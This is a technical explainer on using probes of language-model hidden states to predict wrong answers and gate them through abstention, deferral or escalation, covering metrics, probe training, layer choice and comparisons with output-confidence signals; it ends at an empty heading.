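# Using Internal Error Predictors to Decide When a Language Model Should Abstain, Defer or Escalate

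## What an error gate is and how it is measured

An error gate determines whether each of a language model's answers reaches the user. It uses a score that estimates how likely the answer is to be wrong. If the score crosses a threshold, the system might give no answer, or pass the question to another model or a person.

An error gate is useful because a language model's wrong answers read much like its right ones. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) describe models stating false information confidently, and attribute this partly to models writing one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For example, a model may plausibly begin a sentence with "Pluto is the smallest", since Pluto used to be the smallest planet, but few true endings can follow. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 completed the sentence with "dwarf planet in our solar system",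 which sounds plausible but is false.

Readers are not much help in catching this. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) reports a study in which 301 people estimated how likely a model's answer was to be correct, based on the model's explanation. People overestimated accuracy when they saw the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. The models tested (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) are old, but the finding is about readers, who have presumably changed less.

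Current models answer more factual questions correctly and decline more often than earlier ones, but they still make errors. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a benchmark of factual recall across professional fields, the highest accuracy is 68%, from Claude Fable 5.1. The benchmark also reports how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a correct one. The lowest rate is 4%, from Gemini 4 Argon, so some models already abstain often without a gate. A gate adds a control that the operator can adjust, with effects the operator can measure.

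### The parts of a gate

For every token, each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called the hidden state or activation. OPT-6.7B and LLaMA 2 7B, the two models that Azaria and Mitchell studied, each have 32 layers, and each list has 4,096 entries. A probe is a small classifier trained on these lists to predict a label. It reads information out of the model without changing the model (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*). The simplest common probe, logistic regression, multiplies each entry by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. If the label is "this answer is wrong", the probe is an error predictor, and the number estimates the chance of an error.

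Output confidence is any confidence measure taken from the model's output, such as the probabilities it assigned to its tokens, the agreement between several sampled answers, or a confidence percentage it outputs when prompted. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) uses the broader term "surface features" for anything measurable without reading hidden states, including answer length.

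An error gate compares a risk score with a threshold, τ. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) writes this as a rule that releases the answer to question x when its risk score r(x) is at most τ, and abstains otherwise. The paper chooses τ on a calibration set of labelled examples kept out of probe training, taking the largest value that keeps the error rate among released answers within a target. An operator can also derive τ from how bad each outcome would be, or add a margin for sampling error to get a statistical guarantee that the target is met.

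A system abstains when it gives no answer, defers when it hands the question to another model, and escalates when it hands the question to a person. Researchers use these terms loosely. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, write "deferral/abstention" as if the two were the same. In their system, a probe predicts the model's final answer before the model writes anything, and when the probe's confidence is low, the system "defers" by letting the same model continue. Anyone comparing results across papers has to check what happened to the flagged questions, because an abstention rate and a rate of referral to human staff can be equal but cost very different amounts.

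### Counting flags

Suppose an insurance company runs an assistant that answers 10,000 customer questions a day and gets 1,000 of them wrong. Its gate flags 60% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. A day then looks like this:

| | Flagged | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Right answers | 450 | 8,550 | 9,000 |
| All answers | 1,050 | 8,950 | 10,000 |

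The detection rate is the share of wrong answers that the gate flags, here 60%. The false-alarm rate is the share of right answers that it flags, here 5%. Coverage is the share of questions the assistant may still answer, here 8,950 out of 10,000, or 89.5%. Selective risk is the error rate among the answers that pass, here 400 out of 8,950, or about 4.5%, down from 10% without the gate. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, here 600 out of 1,050, or about 57%.

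Let g(x) equal 1 if the gate releases the answer to question x and 0 if it flags it, and let ℓ(x) equal 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Coverage is the average of g(x). Selective risk is the average of ℓ(x)·g(x) divided by coverage, which for the insurer is 0.04 / 0.895, or about 4.5%. A gate that flagged 1,050 answers at random would catch about 105 errors and leave the selective risk at 10%. A perfect gate would flag exactly the 1,000 wrong answers and release the other 9,000.

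Precision depends heavily on how often the model errs. Suppose the insurer switches to a better model that gets only 200 questions a day wrong, and both of the gate's rates stay the same. The gate now flags 120 wrong answers and 490 right ones. Selective risk is excellent, at about 0.9%, but fewer than one flag in five is a true error, so whoever handles the flags may reasonably doubt that the gate is useful.

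Each of these quantities has other names. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, call coverage "participation" and the part that makes the choice a "selector". *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), which treats the problem as triage, reports an auto-clear rate (coverage), the fraction of would-be errors caught for review (the detection rate), and the fraction of wrong decisions that escape review, which would be 40% for the insurer. "Hallucination rate" is defined in different ways. Phillips and colleagues use it for selective risk, the error rate among answered questions. Artificial Analysis divides wrong answers by all responses that are not correct, including refusals. If the insurer's assistant abstained on every flagged question, its hallucination rate would be 4.5% by the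 first definition and about 28% by the second.

### Moving the threshold

The insurer's figures all come from one threshold, the error score at which the gate flags an answer. Lowering the threshold catches more errors but also withholds more right answers. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk–coverage curve, which is often summarized by the area under it. Phillips and colleagues subtract the area that a perfect ranking would give, so that an error score does not look bad merely because the underlying model makes many errors.

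Catching the last errors tends to require flagging many more right answers. As a rough illustration, we can assume that the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. The insurer's rates of flagging 60% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones then determine how far apart the curves are. Lowering selective risk from 4.5% to 1% with the same score would mean flagging about 38% of the right answers, which would reduce coverage to around 57%.

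AUROC evaluates an error score without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher error score than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Many papers score confidence instead and measure how often the right answer scores higher, which gives the same number. AUROC also equals the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which gives it its name. This curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. AUROC can compare signals that do not share a scale. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses it for that reason, since the confidence percentages that models output are often on the wrong scale and agreement among a few samples can take only a few values.

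In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) reviewed published results on factual questions and found most values between 0.70 and 0.85. *HARISSA* (2026), which builds self-checks into small models that run on local devices, compares a probe that reads the hidden state after the answer with one that reads it before the model begins to write. On the medical questions of MedQA, the first reaches 0.83 and the second only 0.63. On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, they reach 0.92 and 0.81.

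The insurer's gate is good by that standard, since its two rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.91 under the bell-curve assumption. A gate with an AUROC of 0.79, nearer the middle of the range in the review, would catch only about 31% of the wrong answers if it also flagged 5% of the right ones, and selective risk would fall only to 7.5%.

AUROC is an imperfect measure of a gate because it averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would use, while a gate uses only one. Phillips and colleagues found that a strong AUROC does not guarantee reliable behaviour at strict targets. In one test, of Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, scores based on how varied or improbable the model's outputs were could not bring the error rate below 15% at any useful coverage. Adding a correctness probe made a lower error rate achievable.

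The meaning of the score also depends on which two groups it separates. In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, GPT-5.5 scores 0.851 at ranking cases by the probability that a violation will be found, not at ranking its own right answers above its wrong ones. The 95% confidence interval, from 200 cases, runs from 0.80 to 0.90, which is wider than many of the differences between methods that papers report.

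### Ranking and calibration

People often want to read an error score as a probability, but a score that ranks answers well may still be poorly calibrated. A score is calibrated if predicted and actual error rates match: of the answers scored 20% likely to be wrong, 20% are wrong. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which is computed by grouping answers into bins by score and averaging the gaps between each bin's average predicted error rate and its actual error rate, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability of error and y is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Lower is better for both measures.

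Halving all of the insurer's scores would keep the answers in the same order, so AUROC would not change. If the threshold were halved too, the gate would flag the same 1,050 answers. But if the original scores were calibrated, the new ones would be badly calibrated, because answers marked 10% would be wrong 20% of the time. Sarfati and colleagues state more generally that no rescaling that preserves the order can change AUROC.

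An error score can also be well calibrated but unable to separate wrong answers from right ones, and this failure is easier to overlook. If every one of the insurer's answers gets an error score of 10%, calibration is perfect because 10% of the answers are wrong, but AUROC is 0.5. A gate using that score can only release every answer or none. Yona and colleagues make the same argument with a constant confidence of 0.6 for a model that is right 60% of the time. The Brier score doesn't show this problem clearly either. The constant 10% gets 0.09, which looks good next to the 0.25 for a constant 50%, but only because errors are rare.

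Real scores show milder versions of this. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026), a benchmark covering high-stakes fields, found that the methods with the best calibration were not necessarily the best at identifying correct answers. Yona and colleagues estimated how many correct answers a gate would discard, using a simulation matched to a published, well-calibrated model. The simulated model errs on 25% of questions, and its confidence has an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting its error rate to 5% means discarding 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss is still about 28%, and it becomes negligible only from about 0.95. The exact percentages depend on the shape of the simulated scores, but better calibration alone seems unlikely to prevent these losses.

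A gate that only compares scores with a threshold needs good ranking first, and then labelled data for setting the threshold. Calibration matters when someone multiplies the score by the loss from an error or shows it to a user as a percentage. Every gate with a stated target error rate also needs a narrower kind of calibration. Phillips and colleagues measure it by setting the threshold for target error rates from 5% to 30% and recording how far the error rate on new questions is from each target.

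### From the reject option to correctness probes

Classifiers that may decline to answer are much older than language models. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described an optimal rule for rejecting inputs in pattern recognition and derived a general relation between the error rate and the reject rate. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) observed that this line of work assumed the designer fully knows the underlying probabilities. It adopted the name "selective classification", defined coverage and risk much as above, and asked what a learner can achieve from only a sample. One of its results is that, for linear classifiers, there are distributions on which a learner that must never err has to reject every input. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied the idea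 to deep networks by putting a threshold on the network's largest output probability. It noted that this score only has to rank inputs coherently and need not be a true probability. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs to classify, the method could guarantee with 99.9% probability that the right label was missing from the network's top five guesses at most 2% of the time, while answering for almost 60% of the images.

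With language models, the score can come from inside the network. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) added an extra output to models of up to 52 billion parameters and trained it to predict, from the question alone, the probability that the model would answer correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each question to get the labels, and they fine-tuned the whole model along with the new output rather than training a probe on an unchanged model. On trivia questions, the largest model's predictor had an AUROC of 0.864. They also tested it under distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build a predictor and the data it meets in use. On arithmetic, which was not in its training data, its AUROC rose to 0.928, but its probabilities were less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.194 against 0.151 on trivia, and calibration on new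 tasks was often poor. Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network on the hidden states of an unchanged model, recorded while it read 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, and tested the network each time on a topic it had not seen. It labelled 71% to 83% of statements correctly on average, depending on the model, where guessing would give 50%. Prompting OPT-6.7B to judge the statements itself, with a few worked examples, gave about 54%. They proposed that a system could use the classifier to mark a doubtful statement for the reader, or to delete it and generate another.

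## How an error signal is read from a model's activations

To build an error predictor, a developer runs the model on many questions, grades its answers, and trains a probe to predict from the hidden states which answers were wrong. Running the language model takes most of the computation. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used about 160 hours of GPU time on six models, mostly to collect hidden states. Training a probe on the saved states took less than three minutes on an ordinary processor.

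### Collecting and grading answers

The probe needs errors to learn from, so the model has to get a fair number of the questions wrong. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose datasets on which their models had middling accuracy and avoided multiple-choice questions, where a lucky guess gets the same label as real knowledge. In their tests, 160 trivia questions were enough to train a usable probe, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of 48,540. Ashok and May also found that fewer than 1,000 examples were often enough. Errors are scarcer for the insurer in the previous section, whose assistant is wrong 10% of the time, so it would have to grade about 5,000 answers to collect 500 wrong ones.

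Grading gives each answer a label, and the probe learns to predict whatever that label measures. The simplest grading method is to check whether the model's text contains the reference answer. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) did this for trivia questions, after instructing the model to answer briefly. The method is unreliable for longer answers, because a model can mention the right answer while reasoning and then give a different one. It also marks correct paraphrases as errors, so the probe may partly learn to predict unusual wording.

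Other automatic graders, such as ROUGE, measure how much wording an answer shares with the reference and count it as wrong below some cutoff. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) regraded answers with a language model as judge, which agreed better with human graders, and many error detectors that had scored well under ROUGE scored much worse. The AUROC of perplexity, which measures how improbable the model's tokens were, fell by as much as 45.9%. Those detectors were not trained on labels, and a probe that is trained on a grader's labels has more opportunity to pick up that grader's quirks. A test set graded in the same way would not reveal that it had.

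A model judge handles paraphrases better, but its instructions affect the labels. In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o the question, the reference answer and the model's answer. They told it to reject answers that introduced extra information, so a probe trained on these labels may also flag true answers that are too long. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compares judge prompts that ask about faithfulness with ones that ask about factual correctness. The insurer would also have to choose between these, because an answer can be faithful to a policy document but factually wrong if the document is out of date.

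For code, correctness labels can come from a test suite. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) labelled each program by whether it passed its task's unit tests. No one has to judge the programs, but the probe learns to predict whether a program will pass those particular tests, and a program whose bugs they miss is labelled correct. Di Cicco also stopped the model after 1,024 tokens, so some programs may have failed because they were cut off.

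Anyone building a probe must also decide how to treat refusals. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted "I don't know" as wrong, and their probe gave the questions that drew this response some of its lowest correctness scores. The probe therefore partly predicts abstention, which is of little use to a gate because the model has already abstained. Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, excluded every response without a valid final answer, which removed 36% of the responses to maths problems for one of their models, Qwen3 8B.

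### Fitting the probe

The developer now has a label for each answer and one or more saved hidden states. The usual first step is to standardise each entry of the hidden state by subtracting its average over the training questions and dividing by its standard deviation. A logistic probe then computes

p = σ(w·h̃ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here h̃ is the standardised hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and p is the estimated chance that the answer is wrong. A weighted sum of 0 gives p = 0.5, and a sum of 2.2 gives p = 0.9. Many papers train on the label "right" instead, which gives 1 − p.

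Training looks for the w and b that minimise

−(1/n) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖²,

where yᵢ is 1 if answer i was wrong and 0 if it was right. The first part, called cross-entropy, punishes confident mistakes. If an answer is wrong, a score of 0.9 costs 0.11 and a score of 0.1 costs 2.30. The second part is L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, and λ sets its strength.

The penalty matters because each hidden state contains many numbers and labelled examples are few. Di Cicco had 444 programming tasks and 2,560 numbers per hidden state. With more weights than examples, a probe can usually separate the training labels perfectly, even if they were assigned at random. Di Cicco first compressed the hidden states with principal component analysis, which replaces the original entries with a smaller number of combinations of them, and then tried five penalty strengths, of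 which the strongest was chosen most often.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used an even simpler probe, with no penalty to tune. They took the average hidden state for questions the model answered correctly and subtracted the average for questions it answered wrongly. The score is how far a new hidden state lies along the resulting direction, so it ranks answers but is not a probability. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained logistic probes and then applied Platt scaling, which fits a second logistic curve on separate data so that the scores better match observed success rates.

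This correction is especially important if the developer balances the training data. When one label is rare, developers often train on equal numbers of each, as *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does. If the insurer did this, half of the answers in its probe's training data would be wrong. A score of 0.5 would then correspond to a real error rate of about 10%, although the scores could still be used to rank answers.

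### Choosing the layer and the token

Each token's hidden state can draw only on that token and the ones before it, so the last token of the question is the first whose hidden state can reflect the whole question. Ashok and May found that probes on the first quarter of the question's tokens did little better than guessing, and that performance rose sharply near the end. Chat models also add a few fixed tokens between the question and the answer, and Lugoloobi and colleagues tuned which of these to use. Bhatnagar and colleagues found that using the question's last token alone gave an AUROC 0.01 to 0.02 higher than averaging or taking the maximum over all the question's tokens.

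Early layers work poorly, and the best layer usually lies somewhere between the middle of the network and the end. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found it at layer 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Bhatnagar and colleagues saw performance decline in the last few layers of their models. They suggest that these layers discard information about confidence because picking the next token doesn't require it. A developer probably needs to try only a handful of layers, since the AUROC in Di Cicco's model stayed between 0.873 and 0.878 across the last eight.

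### Testing on unseen questions

A developer who tries many layers, tokens and penalties and then reports the best test score will overstate how well the probe works. Lugoloobi and colleagues set aside 20% of the training questions for making these choices and used the test questions only once. Scores on the two sets can differ a lot. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths word problems, the probe chosen for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b at medium reasoning effort had an AUROC of 0.921 on the questions used for choosing and 0.629 on the test questions. Bhatnagar and colleagues report the best-performing layer for each combination of model and dataset, so their main figures may be somewhat optimistic.

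The training and test data also have to be split by question. Hidden states from the same piece of reasoning are very similar, so if some are in the training data and others in the test data, the probe can score well by recognising the question. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* avoids this by keeping all the states from one question in the same fold.

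Even on new questions, a probe may be relying on something trivial, such as prompt length. Longer programming tasks tend to be harder, and Di Cicco found that prompt length alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.657, compared with 0.881 for the probe. To test how much the probe relied on length, Di Cicco used regression to predict each entry of the hidden state from prompt length, subtracted the prediction, and retrained the probe on the remainder. The AUROC fell only to 0.842. This method removes only the linear effect of length, and it does not rule out other shortcuts, such as the topic of the task.

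### Reading before the answer

A probe on the last token of the question adds almost no delay, because the model has to process the question anyway. The score is ready before the first word of the answer, so if the gate flags the question, the system avoids all the computation of generating an answer.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained probes on trivia questions in six models. Across the models, the probes had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.83 on new trivia questions, 0.73 to 0.88 on which country a city belongs to, and 0.78 to 0.86 on simple sums, but only 0.50 to 0.60 on GSM8K. The difficulty is therefore with multi-step word problems rather than arithmetic itself. Part of this difficulty comes from training on trivia, since a classifier trained on GSM8K labelled about 66% of cases correctly, compared with about 50% for one trained on trivia. Lugoloobi and colleagues, who also trained on GSM8K,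 got AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.78 with other models.

Results on multiple-choice questions conflict. Ashok and May could often predict which option a model would choose, but their linear probes were near random at predicting whether the model would be wrong. Bhatnagar and colleagues scored 0.71 to 0.82 on MMLU-Pro, a set of professional and academic multiple-choice questions, without using any of the answer. Their detector was a small neural network, larger than a linear probe, that reads all the question's tokens at one layer.

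Lugoloobi and colleagues asked how the signal changes when a model reasons for longer before answering. They ran gpt-oss-20b at three levels of reasoning effort, generated five answers to each problem, and trained probes to predict whether the most common answer would be right. The average AUROC over three maths datasets fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort, although the model's accuracy rose. The results for individual datasets, including a fourth that is not in that average, are less uniform:

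| Dataset | Test questions | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
| AMC | 2,975 | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 |
| AIME | 30 | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 |

Much of the average decline comes from AIME, which has only 30 test problems. At high effort the model got about 96% of AIME problems right, so the AUROC there depends on one or two errors. Without AIME, the average falls only from 0.81 to 0.77. AUROC still declines on AMC, a set of school competition problems, but not on MATH. The paper's finding that a small neural network recovers much of the lost signal at high effort also depends on AIME. On MATH and GSM8K, the network did worse than the linear probe.

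These probes partly detect how hard a question looks. The AMC problems have difficulty ratings based on secondary-school students' results. Lugoloobi and colleagues predicted these ratings from the hidden states with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect ordering, compared with only 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own success rate. For programming, probes on the small Qwen2.5-Coder 3B reached 0.91, but a classifier given only the words of the task reached 0.86.

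Even the best probe can't predict every error, because models usually sample their answers with some randomness, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Suppose the insurer's assistant has an error rate of 2% on half of its questions and 18% on the other half, which gives the usual 10% overall. A probe that identified the two groups perfectly would have an AUROC of only 0.72, because nothing in a question determines whether the assistant will answer it correctly on a given run.

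### Reading the finished answer

Once the answer is complete, the hidden states also reflect what the model wrote. Bhatnagar and colleagues tested their detector with and without the answer on four datasets and three models. Adding the answer improved the AUROC in all twelve combinations of dataset and model, by about 0.04 on average, and the resulting scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.94. HARISSA's probes, described in the previous section, showed a larger gain on medical questions.

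Even the largest detector takes little computation to run. Bhatnagar and colleagues put the amount at less than 0.1% of the computation for generating one token, but that figure can hold only for their smaller detectors, since they range from 3 to 37 million parameters, or about 0.04% to 0.5% of a 7-billion-parameter model. The main drawback is the delay, because the system must either hold back the whole answer until the score is ready or show text that it may have to withdraw.

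A developer can also put more compute into training. Mrykhin and Malykh inserted a few artificial tokens into the model's input and trained them together with the probe, without changing the model's weights. On trivia with Qwen3 32B, this raised the AUROC from 0.755 to 0.868. In eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, their probe did better before the model answered than a plain linear probe did afterward. Training took 85 minutes on a GPU in a typical case and 27 hours in a demanding one. The extra tokens would presumably change the model's answer, so the probe needs a separate pass through the model.

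A single token may be a poor summary of an answer that runs to thousands of tokens. Ghasemabadi and Niu therefore built Gnosis, which uses the final layer's hidden state at every token in the text, along with the attention maps, which record how strongly each token draws on each earlier one. Gnosis shrinks the hidden states to 192 positions and each attention map to a 256 by 256 grid. Two small networks summarise these inputs, and a third combines the summaries into a probability that the answer is correct. Gnosis has about 5 million parameters in total. Generating the training answers and fitting the predictor for gpt-oss-20b took about 12 hours on two GPUs and cost about $25.

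Across four models, Gnosis had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.96 on competition maths, 0.83 to 0.89 on trivia, and 0.74 to 0.82 on MMLU-Pro. On Qwen3 1.7B, it outperformed a small neural network that read only the final answer token, with AUROCs of 0.95 against 0.86 on maths, 0.87 against 0.71 on trivia, and 0.80 against 0.69 on MMLU-Pro. For that model, hidden states alone did as well as the full system on trivia, while attention maps helped with maths.

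The maths results help show which errors a probe can catch. Bhatnagar and colleagues argue that their detector can identify missing knowledge, but not logical errors or false beliefs that the model learned from its training data. Gnosis suggests that reasoning errors do leave traces somewhere in the text's hidden states and attention maps. False beliefs are harder to detect because a model that has learned a falsehood may process it just as it processes a fact.

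Gnosis takes about 25 milliseconds to score an answer, whether the limit on the answer's length is 12,000 or 24,000 tokens. A separate 8-billion-parameter model trained to grade answers took 0.9 seconds at the lower limit and 2.5 seconds at the higher one. However, the attention maps that Gnosis uses are awkward to collect. At 12,000 tokens, a single map has 144 million entries before Gnosis shrinks it, and a model has one map for every attention head in every layer.

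### Reading while the model writes

A system can also compute a score at every token, or every few hundred tokens, and stop the model partway through. A linear probe adds very little computation. With a 4,096-entry hidden state, it needs about 4,096 multiplications per token, compared with several billion for the language model.

Part of the signal is available before the answer is complete. Bhatnagar and colleagues trained a detector on complete answers to MMLU-Pro questions. Its AUROC was only about 0.05 higher when it was given the whole answer than when it was given the first 5% of the tokens. Gnosis, also trained only on complete answers, came close to its best accuracy with 40% of the text. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* examines models that pass each token through the same layers several times. A probe applied after 48 tokens of reasoning, before any of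 the tested answers had been stated, predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758. Only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong, so the estimate is rough.

These early scores predict whether the whole answer will be wrong. A high score at token 500 doesn't mean that the mistake is at token 500, because the training labels record only whether the final answer was wrong. An early score also can't account for mistakes or corrections the model has yet to make. Finding the faulty sentence requires labels for individual claims, which are much more expensive to collect. Frequent readings also give the gate more chances to raise a false alarm.

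### Access to the activations

All of these methods need the model's internal states. An operator who runs an open-weight model can save them directly if the serving software exposes the right layer. A customer who uses a model through a provider needs the provider to return the activations or compute the score. This requirement also limits the evidence, because apart from the early work by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, the probe studies described so far used models with public weights, the largest of which had 70 billion parameters.

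A partial way around the restriction is to run a second, open model on the same question and answer and read its hidden states instead. Mrykhin and Malykh tried this on trivia with models from two families. Each detector generally did best on answers from the model it was built on, but for any given set of answers the best detector was usually the one built on the largest model, Qwen3 32B, even when another model had written them. Ghasemabadi and Niu trained Gnosis on Qwen3 1.7B and used it to score maths answers from the 4B version. It reached an AUROC of 0.93, against 0.96 for a version trained on the 4B model itself. They found that this kind of transfer works best between models with similar writing styles, and they don't recommend it for unrelated models. An insurer using this approach would also have to host the second model and wait for it to process each answer.

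## Whether internal signals add to what the output shows

A probe requires access to the model's activations and graded answers. It is worth building only if it catches errors that simpler signals (output confidence or a classifier trained on the text alone) miss, or catches errors sooner than they do.

### Cheaper signals

Token probability is the cheapest signal. When a model writes an answer of T tokens, it assigns a probability to each one, and the system can average their negative logarithms:

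U = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where x is the question and yₜ is the t-th token. A high U means that the model gave its own wording a low probability. These numbers are a by-product of writing the answer, but they mix doubt about facts with doubt about phrasing. An assistant that might open with either "The deadline is" or "You have" gives each opening a moderate probability, even if it always goes on to state the same deadline.

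One remedy is to average only over the tokens that state the answer. Another, called P(True), is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and use the probability of the word "True" as the score. P(True) takes one more pass through the model.

Semantic entropy avoids the problem of phrasing by comparing several answers. The system samples K answers to the same question and groups them by meaning. Phillips and colleagues put answers in the same group if they entail each other. If n_c of the K answers fall in group c, the simplest version of semantic entropy is

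SE = −Σ p_c log p_c, where p_c = n_c / K.

Semantic entropy can be calculated by counting the answers that share a meaning, so that "30 days" and "thirty days" count as the same answer, though some versions weight each answer by its probability instead. Suppose the insurer's assistant samples ten answers about a claims deadline, of which seven give 30 days, two give 60 days and one gives 14 days. Counting gives a semantic entropy of 0.80, using natural logarithms. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. This method requires ten extra generations and comparing up to 45 pairs of answers.

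A system can also prompt the model to state its confidence as a percentage. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) found these percentages unreliable in five Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters. Of 15,000 responses, 13,121 gave a confidence of 90% or more. When the prompt asked instead for one of five verbal labels, such as "fairly confident", the labels had a rank correlation of only 0.13 with the percentages.

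The last alternative is a classifier that predicts errors from the text. It might count the words in the question, or measure how long the model's reasoning is and how often it backtracks. Like a probe, it needs graded answers, but it works with any provider that returns the text.

### The information ceiling

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives a general argument that activations can't contain anything about an error that the text lacks. Let O be everything visible when the probe takes its reading, including the system prompt, the question, any retrieved documents and whatever the model has written so far. The model computes its activation A from O by a fixed function, so A = f(O). Let Y record whether the answer is wrong. Anyone who knows O can work out A, so A adds no information about Y:

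I(Y; A | O) = 0.

The left side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much learning A would reduce uncertainty about Y once O is known. The same holds for decisions. If a probe applies a rule h to the activation, then h(A) = h(f(O)), which is also a rule applied to the text, so the best possible rule based on the text does at least as well as the best one based on the activation.

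The argument applies only to a reader with unlimited ability. Such a reader could reach the ceiling by running a copy of the model on the text and applying the probe to the copy, but that is still using the probe, with more compute. If the answer is finished, a reader who knew all the relevant facts could also reach the ceiling by grading it. A word-counting classifier trained on a few thousand examples can do neither. The argument also assumes that O leaves nothing out. If the model saw a system prompt that the text classifier can't see, the activations may well contain information missing from O, and Gao asks anyone comparing the two to state such omissions.

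Similar reasoning applies to token probabilities, which the model computes from the hidden states of its final layer. An ideal error predictor using those hidden states would do at least as well as an ideal one using the probabilities. But real probes are often linear, usually read one layer, and may have only a few hundred training examples. The step from hidden states to token probabilities, by contrast, was trained along with the rest of the model. In practice, therefore, either signal can predict errors better than the other.

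A probe can run before the model answers, adds little delay, and may need less training data. When Gao captured one layer's hidden states in a 7-billion-parameter model, this added no measurable delay to single requests and 0.067% to batches of eight. Hidden states already reflect what the model learned in training, so a probe may need fewer graded answers than a text classifier trained from scratch. Gao points out that a higher score alone does not establish this. Testing it would require comparing the two at several training-set sizes or with equal resources.

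### Where output confidence does better

*Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) compared linear probes with average token probability on 500 trivia questions, using seven models with between 117 million and 7 billion parameters. In the five models with at least 410 million parameters, token probability ranked errors better, by 0.02 to 0.10 AUROC. The probes did better only in the two smallest models, by 0.03 and 0.01. The paper's abstract gives a maximum gap of 0.157, which doesn't match its results table.

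The paper reports the probe's best result across five token positions, which favors the probe. But each probe was trained on only about 400 questions, and six of the seven models were old GPT-2 and Pythia models without instruction training. On the seventh, Qwen2.5 7B, token probability had an AUROC of 0.752 and the probe had 0.671.

Roy and colleagues conclude that the probe's advantage is timing, since it can flag a question before the model writes anything. In Qwen2.5 7B, its AUROC was 0.630 just before the first token and 0.601 four tokens later. In Pythia 1.4B, the figures were 0.663 and 0.580. Only the Pythia difference remains significant after correcting for the seven models tested.

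This timing advantage is narrower than the paper suggests. The pass that produces the hidden state at the end of the question also produces the probabilities for the first token of the response, so a system can measure their entropy just as early. That should work reasonably well when the first token is part of the answer itself, but much less well when the model begins with a stock phrase or long reasoning, so a probe is more useful in those cases.

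Multiple-choice questions are the extreme case, because the first token is the whole answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested Gemma 3 27B on 1,000 factual questions with four options each. Linear probes on the hidden state just before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.59 at best, compared with 0.62 for the probability of the chosen option. Probes on the hidden state also explained 58% of the variance in that probability, so the state did contain the model's confidence, but it seems to have held little further evidence about whether the answer was right.

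Output confidence, however, predicts errors better in some models than in others. The same paper reports an AUROC of 0.90 for GPT-4o's option probabilities on questions from the same dataset, which would leave a probe much less room for improvement.

### Confident errors

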